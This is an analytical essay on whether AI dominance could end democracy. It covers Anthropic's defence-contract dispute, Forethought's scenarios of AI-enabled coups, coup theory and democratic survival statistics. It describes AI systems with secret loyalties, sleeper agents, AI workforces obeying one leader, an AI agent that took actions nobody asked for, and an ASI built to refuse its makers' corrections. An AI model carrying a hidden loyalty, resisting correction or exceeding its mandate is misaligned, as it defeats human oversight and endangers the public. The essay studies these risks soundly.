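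The cost of refusing therefore matters a great deal. The contract was worth at most 100 million dollars a year to Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that all the government's measures together would have cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least twenty times as much. A company of that size can afford to lose one customer over a principle, but hardly any company can afford to lose every customer that also sells to the military. Lin's ruling reduced the cost to roughly the value of the contract. If the full Washington court lets the other ruling stand, the next company to refuse will know that it could lose all its defence work, including work through contractors, without any finding that it meant harm.

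Anthropic's refusal had effects that a replacement supplier could not undo. It made the department's demand, the emails and the assessment public, whereas the public learned of comparable decisions about the atomic bomb decades late. It also led people at other companies to speak up. Thirty-eight people who work on AI at major firms told Lin that the punishment would discourage professional debate about misuse, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Washington supporting their competitor. The government can replace one company with another fairly easily, but all of them hire from the same small group of engineers. If enough of those engineers refused the same work, the number of suppliers would matter much less. It is far from certain that they would refuse, since Beria's scientists and managers did not refuse anything when the state gave them a new boss.

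### What it would achieve with only one supplier

A state that dominated AI could end up with one leading developer, especially if models that help build their successors keep widening the first company's lead over the second. If that company refused to supply the government, the government could not buy an equivalent elsewhere, at least for a while.

The refusal would have less effect on models the government already had. Anthropic cannot switch off a copy of Claude it has delivered, so a government willing to break its contract could keep running it. An old model soon loses its value in a race with a foreign rival, but a two-year-old model might be good enough to watch people at home, who have no competing system. A supplier that wants its limits to hold after delivery has to train them into the model, which is what the Washington majority called manipulation.

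The state would also have the strongest reason to take over a supplier if it had only one. Hegseth raised this possibility when he mentioned the Defense Production Act. He never used the Act, so no court has ruled on whether it can force a company to remove its own safeguards. Truman lost the steel case in 1952 because no statute authorised the seizure, so a government that could point to a statute would have a better chance. It would also argue, correctly, that the country depended on this one company.

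Anthropic could refuse the department in 2026 without anyone having to fear the company, because the department had other suppliers. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the same two contract conditions would have given an unelected company a real veto over the military, and it might next have made demands about its own taxes.

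## The argument that a few people could use AI to seize the state

A sole supplier with a veto over the military might go further and use its AI to take over the state, and so might a president who had taken over the supplier. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect something like this in any country that wins a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Their argument has four steps:

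1. The first state to build ASI gains a decisive military advantage over every state without it.
2. Only a few people control the system. They might be the leaders of one company, the head of a government project or part of the national security establishment.
3. A system that can defeat the armed forces of another great power can also defeat any opponent at home, including its own country's army.
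4. The few people in control therefore have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, and democracy lasts only as long as they want it to.

Katzke and Futerman take their first premise, that superintelligence would bring overwhelming military power, from people who want the United States to race, rather than trying to prove it. One of these people is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over the rest. If superintelligence could defeat foreign armies, he has reason to worry that the people controlling it could defeat the American one too. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would overpower China can reject this conclusion, but then has much less reason to race.

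The first step demands a lot of ASI, which would have to bring a sudden leap in military power and stop a nuclear power from retaliating. The leap would have to be sudden because other states could keep pace with gradual progress or interfere with it. The third step is also doubtful if the AI is only a weapon. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons, but they did not help Truman in Congress. An AI that won wars only by shooting down missiles would be nearly as useless for arresting judges or collecting taxes. Katzke and Futerman, however, have in mind a system that can do almost any mental work. It could also act by itself, unlike a nuclear missile, which people have to launch. The third step would be plausible if such a system had enough machines to command.

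They add that racing makes the danger worse, because the winner would build ASI quickly and in secret, without a public debate about whose orders it should refuse. They think this danger, along with the risks of war and of losing control of the AI, gives both the United States and China a reason to prefer restraint, provided each can check on the other. This part of the argument treats a state as a single actor that wants to survive. But the president or project leader who decides whether to race may also be the person who would end up in control, and that person could see the chance to take power as a reason to race.

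### Replacing the people who can refuse

Katzke and Futerman say little about how a few people would use ASI to take control of a country. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, addressed this question in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people, hacking and running government offices. It could also control robots that replace soldiers. Such AI was far beyond what existed when the paper came out, but many researchers thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that by 2030 companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies.

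Dictators today still depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and Forethought describes three ways in which AI could end that dependence. The most direct is a workforce of AI systems that openly obey one leader. Forethought illustrates it with three short scenarios:

- A company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but the managers say that these would slow the work down.
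- During a confrontation with a rival state, an army buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict.
- A popular president fills the ministries with AI that puts his directives first and checks them only briefly against the law. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts let him continue.

These scenarios could happen without anyone planning a coup. The head of state is often commander-in-chief, so he can reasonably ask that the army's machines obey him. It is also hard to write down what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal.

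A less visible danger is an AI system with a secret loyalty, which would seem to serve the institution that bought it but would really work for somebody else. An executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also try. In 2025 it would have been very hard to put a secret loyalty into a major model, because the work would have involved many skilled people and one of them would probably have noticed. If AI systems did all the work on an executive's orders, there might be nobody to notice. One generation of models could then pass the loyalty on to the next, and years later it might reach the army's AI systems.

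Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Forethought says such deception is still basic and easy to detect, and admits that detection may improve as fast as concealment. But it worries that inspectors would have weaker AI than the company they were inspecting, or too little access to the model and its training data.

The third danger is exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else. It doesn't require any AI in the army or the ministries. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to fall, because the largest training run will probably cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027 and the first company to automate its own research might pull away from the others. A government might also merge the companies' work into a single project for security reasons. Inside each project, managers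 would keep dangerous abilities from most of the staff, but a chief executive or president could insist on having them. As AI replaced the researchers, fewer people would see the best models, and those few could hide how good the models were.

| Danger | Who can refuse or object today | Why they would no longer matter |
|---|---|---|
| AI workforce that openly obeys one leader | Soldiers, officials and the company's engineers | Machines would do their jobs |
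| Secret loyalty | Engineers who notice it, and inspectors who reject the model | AI would do the engineering, and inspectors might not find it |
| Exclusive access | Rival companies, legislators and outside experts | Their own AI would be too weak to understand or counter the plan |

These dangers make one another more likely. An executive whose AI workforce openly obeys him can order it to make the systems he sells secretly loyal to him. A president with exclusive access to the best AI could ask it how to persuade the army to buy machines that obey him.

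Forethought combines all three in a fictional scenario set in 2030. The American government puts all advanced AI development under Project Prometheus, led by Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his work into weapons, so he makes all later systems secretly loyal to him, and outside testers cannot detect this. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House on Reeves's orders, and he declares himself head of state.

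Reeves seems to believe that he is preventing a war. James Schlesinger in 1974 and Mark Milley in 2021 also feared what a president might do with weapons, but they could only ask officers to check with them first, while Reeves does not have to ask anyone. The scenario makes things easy for him, since the government gives one man very broad authority, every test fails, and none of the researchers he replaces raises the alarm. It shows how the dangers could combine, but it is not evidence of how likely they are. Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" without giving a probability.

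### Armies, companies and elected governments

In a military coup, whoever controls the armed machines turns them against the government. That could be a head of state whose orders the machines put above the law, which would be executive capture, or someone outside the chain of command who secretly controlled the machines or had hacked them. The army would not need to be fully automated, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Forethought expects armies to be cautious about machines that can fight without people, but thinks competition with other armies will push them to adopt the machines anyway, especially when they are at war or threatened with it.

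People outside the government could also seize power. Today, building a private army takes many people and a lot of time, so a government would notice and stop it. Forethought imagines a company that replaces its employees with AI, earns enormous sums, and builds factories and general-purpose robots for ordinary business. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive uses the factories to make weapons and takes over the state. In this scenario, the government has no good reason to act until the company is already strong enough to resist.

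Coup statistics are no guide to whether a company's leaders could use AI to seize the state. Powell and Thyne (2011), whose list of coups other researchers have built on, count only attempts by elites within the state apparatus, which would exclude an attempt by a company's chief executive. The nearest precedent may be the East India Company's private army, but its soldiers were on a different continent from the British government.

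An elected government could reach a similar result without using force. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could lawfully have every tax return and building permit of his opponents examined, and leave his friends alone. He could also use AI to replace the staff of bodies meant to check him, such as an electoral commission, and to plan his campaigns better than any rival could. Soldiers and judges who would refuse to join a military coup might go along with each small step of backsliding, because they may never face a single moment when they have to choose a side. Democracies already weaken in this way without AI, so this route needs the least new technology.

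A ruler who took power by any of these routes could then use loyal machines to replace the people who had helped him. Augustus had to keep paying his soldiers, but machines would not need pay. If the country also dominated AI, no foreign state could remove him, and Forethought warns that he could in effect control the rest of the world.

### How officers decide whether to join a coup

Mature democracies rarely have coups, or even coup attempts. According to Forethought, this is because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The point about soldiers' expectations is close to the main idea of *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of coups by the political scientist Naunihal Singh.

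Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game, in which everybody wants to do what everybody else is doing. Each officer's choice then depends on what he believes the others will do, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains. Singh rejects the common views that a coup is a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or an election among officers, which the more popular side wins.

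For illustration, suppose an officer values being on the winning side at 10 if he agrees with it and 6 if he doesn't, and being on the losing side at 0. Let *p* be the chance, in his opinion, that the coup will succeed. If he dislikes the coup, joining it is worth 6*p* to him and staying loyal is worth 10(1 − *p*), so he joins when *p* is above 62.5%. If he likes the coup, he joins when *p* is above 37.5%. His political views therefore affect his choice only when *p* is between 37.5% and 62.5%.

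Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, which is why they usually head for the radio station. If enough officers believe the claim, it becomes true. In an old democracy, the same logic works against a coup. Every officer thinks *p* is close to zero, so even those who want a coup do not join, which confirms the others' belief.

Much of Singh's evidence comes from interviews in Ghana, where he studied seven coup attempts between 1967 and 1981. Most of the officers told him their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, highlights his finding that officers did not want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause, which helps to explain why most coups kill few people. Singh also studied the Soviet coup of August 1991. All the high-ranking officers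 supported it, and the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side spread the belief that soldiers were deserting, and the plotters became almost sure that their troops would disobey. They called off the attack on the parliament building, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

Singh's data cover every known coup attempt from 1950 to 2000. In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) compare his count with their own and with one by the political scientist Erica De Bruin.

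| Count | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Attempts from below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% | 197 (42%) |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% | 189 (46%) |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% | 286 (60%) |

The last column differs partly because Singh and De Bruin sort attempts by the leaders' rank, while Albrecht and colleagues count even a general as "below" if he was not part of the political elite. Singh finds that attempts from the top are much more likely to succeed, as do Albrecht and colleagues. Singh argues that this is because senior generals can more easily convince other officers that the outcome is settled.

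In a review of Singh's *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) doubts Singh's reading of the data. Generals also command more troops, so their success in coups could be due to military force. If so, coups are closer to battles than Singh thinks.

In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) objects that Singh starts in 1950 and takes seven of his eight detailed cases from one country. Beliefs mattered a good deal in older cases. In July 1944 the German plotters and their enemies both assumed that soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he was alive, and the plot lost its support when people learned he had survived. In February 1936 more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied central Tokyo. The army's leaders were divided until the emperor ordered them to put down the revolt, and hardly anyone would defy an emperor they considered divine.

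The failed coup in Turkey on 15 July 2016 raises the same doubt, although it supports Singh in one respect. Middle-ranking officers led it, as Esen and Gumuscu (2017) note, and such coups tend to fail. Henri Barkey told Young (2017) that too few soldiers were on the streets and that many did not seem to know what they were supposed to be doing. The plotters tried to persuade and then force the chief of staff, Hulusi Akar, to join them. He refused, and according to The Nation's *Why Turkey’s Coup Failed* they held him hostage until loyal officers freed him the next day. But the plotters seized a television station and announced that they were in charge, as plotters should under Singh's theory. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan responded through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks, although Singh had thought that street protests would not stop a coup.

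### What changes if a coup needs few officers

Almost every failure in Turkey was a failure to get people to cooperate. Soldiers did not know their task, their chief would not lead them, and civilians stood in the way. Even Sulla had to tell his legions what they stood to lose before they would march on Rome. Machines that obeyed one person would have their orders and would carry them out without waiting to see which side was winning, so *p* in the example above would no longer affect what they did.

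The coordination game would then stop protecting old democracies. At present a plotter has to overcome the shared belief that coups do not happen there. If he needed no one to join him, that belief would not stop him, and it might help him by keeping the other side from preparing. The outcome would depend on who had more and better machines, so the battle theory that Singh rejected would apply instead of his own. His finding about bloodshed might also no longer hold, because officers on the losing side give up partly to save their men, and a commander of machines would not have that reason to give up.

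Part of Singh's theory would still apply if several people each controlled some of the machines, because each would have to guess what the others would do. But there might be five of them instead of five hundred, and five people can meet in a room, as Khrushchev and his colleagues did before they arrested Beria. That would make it easier to agree on a coup, and also to agree on stopping one.

Singh's data cover coups only until the plotters take power or fail, but a new ruler must also get officials and workers to obey. In March 1920 rebel troops took Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Officials refused to carry out his orders, workers held a general strike, and he gave up after four days. Forethought argues that AI workers could make strikes useless. That would require automating much of the economy as well as the army, which would probably take longer than the coup, and a plotter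 who seized power before then could fail as Kapp did.

*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) attributes the steady success rate of about 50% to when plotters choose to act, rather than to how strong governments are. In its theoretical model, plotters act as soon as the chance of winning justifies the risk of hanging. If they care about victory and death equally, they act when that chance reaches about 50%, whatever kind of government they face. If the model is right and AI made coups easier, plotters would act in situations where they now wait. There would be more attempts, but the success rate might hardly change, so the rate alone would not reveal the increased danger.

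We can also learn little about rich democracies from past coups, because most happened elsewhere. Of 29 coups and attempts between 2010 and about 2017, 22 took place in the least developed group of countries, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*. It is therefore hard to say how much less safe rich democracies would be if officers mattered less. They might have other protections that nobody has had to test.

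### Whether superintelligence would end democracy by default

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* makes a bolder claim than Forethought's. It argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would end democracy by default, even if a democracy built it and it did what its makers wanted. Suppose DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first ASI and the head of the programme decides to take power. Democracy would then continue only if he allowed it. If the president sent the army to seize the data centres, the ASI would defeat it. If Congress ordered him to hand over the system, he could refuse, and Congress has no army of its own to enforce the order.

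The essay describes two ways such a seizure might be avoided. In one, AI improves slowly and many people have it at every stage, so the newest system could never beat all the copies of the previous one. The essay argues that this is unlikely, because the best models need very expensive computers and because releasing them widely would make misuse more likely.

In the other, the ASI itself protects democracy and refuses orders to violate people's rights. The law could require developers to train it this way and open the training to inspection, before anyone has a system strong enough to ignore the law. But such an ASI would also have to refuse its makers' attempts to change it, so they could not correct a mistake in its training. The essay also points out that an AI that protected democracy forever could block any better form of government that people might invent.

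One reader replied that the essay's "strong default" overstates the case. The reader expects a messy contest without a single winner, because dozens of serious developers in rival countries are working on AI. This is a good objection to the story about DARPA, but a weaker one to the case of a president who buys from all the domestic developers, as the Pentagon can now, since he could command machines from several companies at once.

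The same reader points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States had overwhelming military superiority and still could not set up a stable government. A ruler needs people's cooperation, and winning battles does not secure it. This is correct and casts doubt on any plan to go straight from a powerful AI in a data centre to control of a country. But the Americans in those wars were foreigners who often did not speak the language, and American voters grew tired of the casualties and the cost. A president who seized power at home would start with working ministries, tax records and police. If the AI could do most of the officials' work, he would also need less cooperation.

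The reader also observes that people once expected nuclear weapons to lead to authoritarian rule, which did not happen. The comparison is weak because nuclear weapons cannot do the work of government officials, and the American monopoly on them lasted only four years.

The essay assumes that the people around the DARPA chief would go along with him, but people often leak, sabotage or quit when a colleague makes an illegitimate grab for power. Forethought answers that he would already have replaced them. Both could be right at different times, because insiders are a strong protection while the project still needs them and a weak one afterwards. Much therefore depends on whether a project can replace its engineers before anyone outside understands what it is doing.

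The reply ends by distinguishing two meanings of ASI. If ASI means a machine with more intellectual and physical power than the whole United States, it might take another five to fifteen years to arrive, and democracies would have time to adapt. If it means something like a country of geniuses in a data centre, the data centre would still need electricity and staff from the country around it. This dependence would be a serious problem for a company that defied the government, which could cut off the power. It would restrain a president much less, because in a crisis he might well decide who gets electricity.

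### Speed, a single leader and obedient AI

These arguments depend mostly on three assumptions: that AI improves too quickly for anyone to respond, that one person or group gets far ahead of everyone else, and that the AI does what that person or group wants. Developments in 2026 support each to a different degree.

The evidence on speed is mixed. If AI-run research were already letting the leaders pull away, the American lead over China should be growing fast, but the newest estimate of that lead is at most nine months, barely above the earlier average of seven. These estimates leave out unreleased models, though, which matter most for Forethought's argument, so they could miss a company that had started to pull away in private.

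One ability did arrive faster than the government could react. Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software weaknesses by itself, eight weeks before Trump ordered his voluntary review of such models. Other developers had similar abilities fairly soon. Freely downloadable models lag about six to seven months behind the best private ones in hacking, so an exclusive lead seems to last about half a year, though that could be long enough to matter in a period of very rapid progress.

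Nothing so far suggests that a single company will soon take the lead. When the Department of War dropped Anthropic in February, OpenAI announced a deal within hours. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a government project to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a project would bring America much closer to the Prometheus scenario, but none has replaced the competing companies. An executive taking over the country therefore looks unlikely for now.

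Control of access is more concentrated. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, and its partners included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase. Giving the model to many defenders first is much safer than limiting it to a few executives, but no law governed whom Anthropic included, and another company might give access to its allies instead.

Competition among companies does less to prevent a president from seizing power. A president already commands the armed forces, whichever company makes their machines. If five suppliers all agreed to build systems that put his orders first, they would create the danger Forethought describes without secrecy or a monopoly. A seizure of power through an elected government therefore looks more plausible in 2026 than one through a company, although it too would require far more of the army and the ministries to be automated.

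AI agents still do things that nobody asked for, as the Anthropic test model did when it submitted visa applications. A plotter could not safely rely on such a system, and might lose power to it soon after seizing the state. But this unpredictability is not much of a safeguard, because it is a risk to everyone else too.

Refusals that a developer has trained into its AI would be a better safeguard because they are deliberate, but the dispute over Anthropic's contract has made them riskier for suppliers. The Department of War's "any lawful use" clause also leaves open who decides what is lawful. According to Forethought, today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators judge whether an order is legal. Without those operators, no one would judge legality unless the AI did.

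Under the September ruling in Washington, a company could lose its defence business for training its model to refuse orders of doubtful legality, the kind a president would give during a coup.

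## How long democracies last, and what oil wealth does to the odds

Rich democracies have hardly ever ended. That record, which covers more than a hundred countries instead of a few famous ones, is probably the best reason to expect American institutions to outlast AI dominance. But the governments in it, like those in the earlier cases, all needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers. Oil states offer a partial test of how much that need mattered, because their governments can be rich without needing much from their citizens.

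### Income and survival

Most rich countries are democracies. This may be because dictatorships turn into democracies as they get richer. Or perhaps dictatorships end at any income, because of a lost war or a dictator's death, and the democracies that follow survive only where people are rich. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, tested both ideas on 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990. They classified each country each year as a democracy or a dictatorship and counted how often each kind of government ended at each level of income.

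Their counts mostly support the idea that wealth helps democracies survive. The richer a democracy was, the less likely it was to break down. But of 123 dictatorships, only 19 developed for long enough to become what the researchers call modern, and only about five of those became democracies at roughly the expected income.

| Income per person | Years of democracy observed | Breakdowns | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 50 years |
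|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% | under 1% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% | 5% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 184 | 7 | 3.8% | 14% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% | 18% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 107 | 2 | 1.9% | 39% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 113 | 1 | 0.9% | 64% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% | 66% |
| Over $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Incomes are in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. The last column is a calculation that assumes a country keeps the same income and risk for fifty years. The only breakdown between $6,001 and $7,000 was Argentina's 1976 coup. There were none above $7,000, which is roughly $21,000 in today's money.

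The record of no breakdowns in 619 years fits any yearly risk up to roughly 0.5%. A clean run of that length would happen about 29% of the time if the true risk were 0.2% a year, and about 4% of the time if it were 0.5%. Those years also come from perhaps two dozen countries, most of them American allies during the Cold War. American protection may have helped to keep several of them democratic at once, but a dominant United States would have no such protector.

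Wealth may stabilize dictatorships too. Their chance of ending peaked at 6.4% a year when income was between $5,001 and $6,000, and fell above that. The evidence on the richest ones is thin, since it covers only 30 years of dictatorship and one transition. But an AI-dominant state that became a dictatorship would also be very rich.

Not everyone accepts this account of income. Carles Boix argues in *Democracy, Development and the International System* that development both brings democracies about and keeps them going. *Level of Development and Democracy* looks at Latin America from 1945 to 1996 and finds that income predicted democracy much less well there, because poor democracies survived and some fairly rich ones fell. Other researchers think wealth and democracy both go back to particular events in early modern Europe. The United States looks safe on any of these views. But if wealth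 itself doesn't protect democracy, the enormous wealth AI might bring wouldn't either.

Age seems to help as well. Milan Svolik, a political scientist at Yale, argued in 2008 that some democracies are consolidated and face practically no risk of returning to dictatorship, while others have survived so far only by luck. He estimated statistically which were which, and found that rich countries were more likely to consolidate and that recessions endangered only unconsolidated democracies. In 2015 he reported that the risk of breakdown drops sharply when a democracy is about twenty years old, because coups become rarer. Takeovers by elected leaders do not become rarer in the same way, so two centuries of elections should protect the United States better against a military coup than against a takeover by a president.

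Using newer data, Daniel Treisman of the University of California, Los Angeles, concluded in 2023 that, judging by history, rich and long-established democracies are still extremely unlikely to break down. He thought the recent troubles of other democracies were roughly what one would expect given their lower incomes and shorter histories.

All these counts depend on a yes-or-no decision about whether a country is a democracy. Hungary was well above the $7,000 line when Viktor Orbán's government rewrote the constitution and the election law after 2010. Some researchers later stopped classing it as a democracy, which would add a breakdown to the bottom row. A researcher who asks only whether the opposition could still win an election might leave the row at zero.

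### A small risk over fifty years

If the risk of breakdown is *p* each year, a democracy lasts *n* years with a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Survives 30 years | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 86% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 74% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 55% | 36% | 13% |

Watching one country for a decade wouldn't be enough to tell these rows apart, because even at a 2% annual risk a democracy survives ten years 82% of the time. The clean record of rich democracies fits the top two rows, so the past alone puts the chance of surviving 50 years somewhere between 78% and nearly 100%. At the low end, the chance of losing democracy within 50 years is about one in five, which is a large risk when a state's AI lead might be permanent.

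The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, so it underestimates how many democracies in a group survive if their risks differ. Suppose half the democracies in a group face a yearly risk of 0.1% and the other half 2%. The average risk in the first year is 1.05%, which the formula converts to a 59% chance of lasting fifty years. But 66% would survive, because the fragile democracies fall early and the average risk among the rest declines. Svolik makes this point about mixtures, which suggests that a very old democracy is safer than an average one.

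The annual risk can also jump. A state might spend twenty years at 0.1% and then automate its army and ministries, raising the risk to 2% for the next thirty years. Its chance of reaching year fifty would be 53%, and there would have been no warning in the first twenty years. Shared shocks, such as the Depression in the 1930s, raise the risk in many countries at once.

Democracy can also return after a breakdown, as it did in Argentina in 1983. In Przeworski and Limongi's data, dictatorships with incomes above $5,000 gave way to democracy at a rate of 5.7% a year, or once in about 18 years. If *p* is the yearly chance of breakdown and *r* the yearly chance of return, a country is a democracy for a share *r*/(*p* + *r*) of the very long run. With a 0.5% chance of breakdown and a 5% chance of return, the share is 91%. If a dictator with machines that obeyed him could cut the chance of return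 to 0.1%, the share would fall to 17%, though the fall would take centuries. So AI might do more harm by making dictatorships harder to end than by making democracies easier to overthrow.

### The American score since 2023

The Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, tracks democratic decline that is more gradual than outright breakdown. More than 4,200 scholars and other experts rate countries on hundreds of features, and V-Dem combines some of the ratings into an index of liberal democracy from 0 to 1. The index covers elections, as well as the courts, legislatures and civil liberties that limit a government between elections.

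V-Dem's democracy score for the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025 (Nord, Altman and colleagues 2026, *Democracy Report 2026*). In 2025 alone the score fell 24%, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries. For the first time in more than fifty years, V-Dem does not class it as a liberal democracy. The largest fall was in Congress's ability to limit the president, from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest level in over a century. The experts' rating of how likely Congress is to question or investigate executive wrongdoing fell from 3.2 to 1.4 on a scale of 0 to 4. The courts' rating fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

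According to Nord and colleagues, Orbán needed more than four years to do as much damage in Hungary, and Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey each needed about a decade.

Elections hardly contributed to the fall in the score. V-Dem rates elections only in years when a country holds them, so the election part of the 2025 score still reflects the November 2024 vote, which V-Dem considers free and fair. A rating of the November 2026 midterms will replace it. The president's party lost both chambers in those midterms, which is good evidence that votes still decide who sits in Congress.

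If the scores are right, the clean record above $7,000 may no longer be the best guide. In 2021, Vanessa Boese and colleagues used V-Dem's data to study democracies that had begun to decline. According to the summary in von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), they found that economic development makes such a decline less likely to start but gives no protection once it has started, and that only about a fifth of these democracies avoided a breakdown.

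Most of those countries were poorer and younger democracies than the United States, so a one in five chance would be far too pessimistic. Nord and colleagues also list ten countries that were moving back towards democracy in 2025, including Brazil and Poland, where voters had replaced the government. Poland's score is still below its 2015 level, partly because some of the old government's changes were hard to undo.

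V-Dem depends on experts' judgement, and critics doubt that the judgement stays constant. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that countable signs of democratic decline, such as how often ruling parties lose elections or leaders evade term limits, had changed little over the previous decade. They suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers replied that modern autocrats use methods that such counts miss. They also said they had looked for growing pessimism among their experts and found little.

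Nord and colleagues say American democracy has fallen back to its level in 1965, the year Congress outlawed the devices Southern states had used to stop Black citizens from voting. They acknowledge that the faults are very different now. The comparison shows how much the score depends on the weight given to the right to vote and to limits on the president, and reasonable people would weigh them differently. Experts at American universities were also rating a government that was cutting universities' funding.

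Other evidence does not depend on anyone's ratings. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025 while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all of them minor, and he dismissed the independent inspectors of at least 17 agencies. Most AI policy in those years was also made through executive action. The direction of the change is therefore fairly clear, though its size is uncertain.

### What kept democracies going

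Von Knebel reviews the research on why democracies arose and why they lasted, and asks how large-scale automation would affect each reason. Rulers shared power partly because they needed mass armies, taxes to pay for wars and educated workers. Fear of revolt also played a part, as in Britain in 1832, though von Knebel gives it less weight. Once democracies existed, they seem to have had advantages over dictatorships. One estimate is that income per person rises by about 20% after a country democratises. Democracies have also won an unusually large share of their wars, and they handled information better than the Soviet planners, who could not process enough of it.

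AI could weaken the advantages that democracies have over dictatorships. Governments with autonomous weapons need fewer recruits, and companies with AI workers need fewer graduates. If AI systems make most discoveries, there is no obvious reason they would make more of them in a democracy. Von Knebel thinks the advantage in handling information is the most likely to vanish, because a dictatorship could feed everything it knows about its people into one system without worrying about their privacy. Elites might then see elections as a burden with no benefit.

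The review mostly leaves out factors such as democratic neighbours and a country's past experience of political pluralism, because they were less central to the rise of democracy. But these may be what keeps an old democracy going. Some of democracy's advantages are also uncertain. One study of 132 countries found that autocracies innovate less, but other studies found no difference, and democracies may win wars mainly because they choose carefully which ones to fight.

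More importantly, those advantages matter only to a state with competitors. A badly governed state usually loses ground to better-governed ones. An AI-dominant state would have no competitors, so its rulers could give up democracy, and whatever efficiency came with it, and still be in the lead.

Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is more hopeful about the rich democracies. He expects AI to widen the gap between most workers and those who own capital or have rare skills, but thinks faster growth and capable governments may offset the damage, as governments have done before. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, doubts that earlier automation is a good guide, because AI takes over mental work, spreads worldwide quickly and matters to national security. But he also thinks AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

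Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, points out that states have existed for about five thousand years and that almost all of them were dictatorships until the last two hundred. Other trends have lasted a couple of centuries and then reversed, including democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe. Garfinkel also expects automation to reverse the way industrialisation helped democracy. Factory owners had less to fear from voters than landlords did, because land is easier to redistribute than a factory, and they had more to fear from strikes. Once machines did the work, strikes would be useless and most people would live on welfare payments, so the rich would have more to lose from elections and less to lose by ending them. He imagines the present as a brief period between industrialisation and full automation when conditions are right for democracy.

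He thinks there is about an 80% chance that a much smaller share of people will live under proper democracy in a thousand years than today, assuming at least a million people still exist and govern themselves. He has since said that nobody should take the figure as rigorous. One reader pointed out that he had not counted the trends that continued after lasting two centuries, and thought an estimate closer to 50% would be safer until somebody did.

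A democracy with only a 0.1% risk of failing each year has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years without a break, so someone could agree with Garfinkel and still think that American democracy will very probably survive the next fifty years.

### Whether democracy needs riflemen

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* ties democracy to the kind of soldier who wins wars. Armoured horsemen were expensive, and autocracies could supply them more easily than democracies. Guns then made large numbers of ordinary men decisive, so governments had to motivate them. If drones and robots now beat riflemen, governments may no longer need popular support to be strong.

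Readers disputed the history. One observed that pikes, longbows and guns had defeated knights by about 1500, centuries before most of Europe had anything like democracy. Another credited Athenian democracy to citizens rich enough to buy heavy armour, while a third credited it to the poorer men who rowed the city's warships. A theory that fits both accounts of Athens would probably fit almost any case.

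Mass armies may have helped people win the vote, but democracies have kept it for decades without them. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither restricted the vote afterwards. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has been a democracy ever since. However, the soldiers who remained in Britain and the United States were human and could refuse orders.

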